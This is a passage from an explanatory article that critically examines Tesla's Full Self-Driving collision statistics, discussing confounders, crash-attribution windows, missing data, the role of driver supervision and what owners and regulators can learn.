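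In the combined figures, FSD travels about 2.5 times as many miles per major collision as cars driven by hand. Part of that advantage comes from FSD doing more of its miles on highways, where crashes are rarest. If its miles had the same mix of roads as those driven by hand, the advantage would fall to 1.9 times.

### What could explain the remaining difference

Tesla acknowledges in the dossier that it could not control for weather, traffic, time of day or how complicated the driving was. Owners decide when to switch FSD on, and they may prefer to drive by hand in a snowstorm. Suppose FSD has no effect on safety, and cars have 0.2 major collisions per million easy miles and 1.2 per million hard ones. If 90 per cent of FSD miles are easy, against 60 per cent of miles driven by hand, the overall rates are 0.3 with FSD and 0.6 by hand. FSD would look twice as safe only because people used it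 more on easy miles.

Nobody outside Tesla knows whether the real imbalance is that large, but Tesla's European data gives an idea of how much circumstances matter. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features had 0.117 major collisions per million highway miles in Europe and 0.213 in North America. That 45 per cent difference is as large as the one between FSD and manual driving on North American highways.

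The drivers and cars being compared may also differ. Koopman suggests that people who pay for FSD could be older or live in places with better roads. Tesla's FSD figures come only from cars with its Hardware 4 computer, while its definition of the manual-driving group doesn't have that limit.

Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before it. Federal reporting rules use 30 seconds. If a driver took control eight seconds before a crash because FSD had put the car in a bad position, Tesla would count that as driving by hand. The shorter window seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. To close it with the same mix of roads, FSD crashes would have to almost double, from 382 to about 740, and some of the crashes in the wider window would have nothing to do with FSD.

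Missing crash data is harder to assess. In its Autopilot investigation, NHTSA found that Tesla mostly received data only on crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and that airbags go off in only 18 per cent of crashes reported to American police. The car also needs a phone signal and an undamaged antenna to send a report. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it received no data.

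If the same share of crashes is missing from both groups, the comparison still holds. But the missing share could be higher with FSD on if crashes with FSD on more often happen at full speed, with nobody braking, and destroy the antenna. Tesla doesn't publish a count of deaths, which would help outsiders check this.

Tesla's definitions may also miss some crashes that kill people outside the car. Tesla defines a minor collision as one that changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds without firing a restraint. When a 1,900 kg car hits an 80 kg pedestrian at 40 mph, the car slows by only about 2.6 km/h. Tesla might still record the crash if it fired the device that lifts the hood to protect pedestrians. Otherwise, a fatal crash could count as neither a major nor a minor collision. The figures are therefore weakest on harm to people outside the car, which drivers also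 tend to leave out when they weigh the risks for themselves.

### The driver is part of the result

All of these rates are for cars supervised by a person. Tesla says FSD's safety comes partly from the driver's ability to take over and "is not contingent on flawless performance". A driver deciding whether to look away needs to know how often the car would crash without help (p in the watching formula), which these collision rates don't measure.

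A rate of one major collision in 5 million miles could come from software that makes a dangerous error every 50,000 miles and drivers who correct 99 of every 100 errors. It could also come from software that errs every 500,000 miles and drivers who correct 9 of every 10. If everyone stopped watching, cars with the first software would crash ten times as often as cars with the second. The collision rate depends on how well drivers supervise, so a low rate doesn't show that an owner can safely stop watching.

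One set of results in Tesla's dossier bears on p more directly. In six European cities, trained drivers took FSD round fixed routes full of difficult junctions, and Tesla recorded a failure whenever they had to intervene to keep the car safe or legal. They intervened at 846 of 34,024 traffic lights, or one in 40, and at 191 of 2,707 stop signs, or one in 14. Tesla reports no safety-critical events, and many of these errors might have led to a fine or honking rather than a crash. The routes were also harder than ordinary driving. Even so, a car that needs correcting at one stop sign in 14 is far from ready to drive in a city unsupervised.

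Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles by Tesla's robotaxis, which carry paying passengers in Austin, Texas. It compared that rate, one crash per 57,000 miles, with one minor collision per 229,000 miles for American drivers. The robotaxi count may include bumps too slight to meet Tesla's definition of a minor collision, so the fourfold gap is not a clean measure of the software and does not show how much supervision contributes.

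The trend favours Tesla. Between 2024 and 2025, major collisions per mile on FSD fell by 40 to 43 per cent on each type of road except highways, although only the fall on urban collector roads was statistically significant. Minor collisions fell by similar amounts on those roads, and all three falls were significant. On highways the rate of major collisions rose by 17 per cent, which could easily be chance. Tesla concludes that FSD is becoming safer even as drivers rely on it more. If supervision did weaken in that year, it did not weaken enough to cancel out the better software on roads other than highways.

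Tesla also offers evidence that drivers keep paying attention. Across 28,307 lane changes in Europe, drivers using FSD made a visual check slightly more often than people driving by hand before moving left (92 against 91 per cent), and clearly more often before moving right (92 against 81). However, these were drivers of Tesla's engineering vehicles, and a check could be a glance at the car's screen rather than at a mirror or side window. Changing lanes also prompts a driver to look, whereas the system can fail without any such prompt.

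### Two records without a collision

Tesla's engineering fleet in Europe drove about a million miles on FSD without a collision. By the rule of three, that excludes only rates above three collisions per million miles. Tesla's European customers have about 1.2 major and minor collisions per million miles when driving by hand, so they would have had a 31 per cent chance of covering the same distance without one. Tesla's trained drivers also covered almost two million miles by hand without a collision, so the FSD record may owe as much to them as to the software.

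The customers' record is much stronger. EVwire (2026) reports that between 10 April and 26 July 2026, Tesla owners in five European countries drove 26.0 million highway miles on FSD with no collisions. Teslas driven by hand had 88 collisions in 266.8 million miles. At that rate, the FSD cars would have had between eight and nine collisions, and the chance of none would be about one in 5,000. Luck does not plausibly explain the difference, but easier conditions or more careful drivers could. On other roads, the FSD cars had six collisions in the same period.

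About 70,000 customers had contributed to Tesla's European data by late August, according to EVwire. Split equally, 26 million miles would be about 370 per customer. An owner who drives 370 miles without a failure can rule out only failure rates above about one in 120 miles, so the fleet's record contains information that no owner could have gathered alone.

### What an owner can learn, and what has to come from elsewhere

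An owner can discover that a system is unreliable much faster than they can confirm that it is reliable. If a car made a dangerous error only once in 10,000 miles on average, an owner would have about a 5 per cent chance of seeing one in the first 500 miles. An owner who sees one that early has good reason to doubt that the error rate is so low, and a month without another error does little to remove that doubt.

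Owners can also learn about things that happen on every trip. Ten trials in an empty car park, well away from people and obstacles, would give a fair idea of how far a car using Summon rolls after the user releases the button. Regular commuters can learn which slip road confuses FSD and how late it usually brakes for a particular light, which helps them supervise because they know where to be ready.

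Drivers can't judge from personal experience how likely the system is to fail in ways that happen once in 100,000 miles, or how it handles fog if they drive only in sunshine. If they brake, they also can't tell what the car would have done otherwise. Testers can investigate these situations on a closed track, where they can let the car fail. For example, they can send it towards an inflatable truck in artificial fog and record whether it stops. They would have to repeat the tests after major software updates.

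Tests on a track will still miss situations that nobody thought to include, so regulators also need records from the road. The most useful record would be a count of driver interventions in each kind of weather, with a simulation of what the car would have done without them. In their letter, the senators note that NHTSA does not require carmakers to submit even the distance their cars travel, and they urge the agency to collect it, along with road type and operating conditions. Tesla could also switch FSD on and off at random for willing subscribers and compare their crashes with and without it, which would remove most of the doubt caused by differences in who uses the system and where.

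A trial like that could show that people are safer supervising FSD than driving without it. It would not justify looking away, because its drivers would all be watching the road, or supposed to be. Looking away would require good evidence that p is very low on the road ahead and in the current weather, and neither Tesla nor any regulator has published it.
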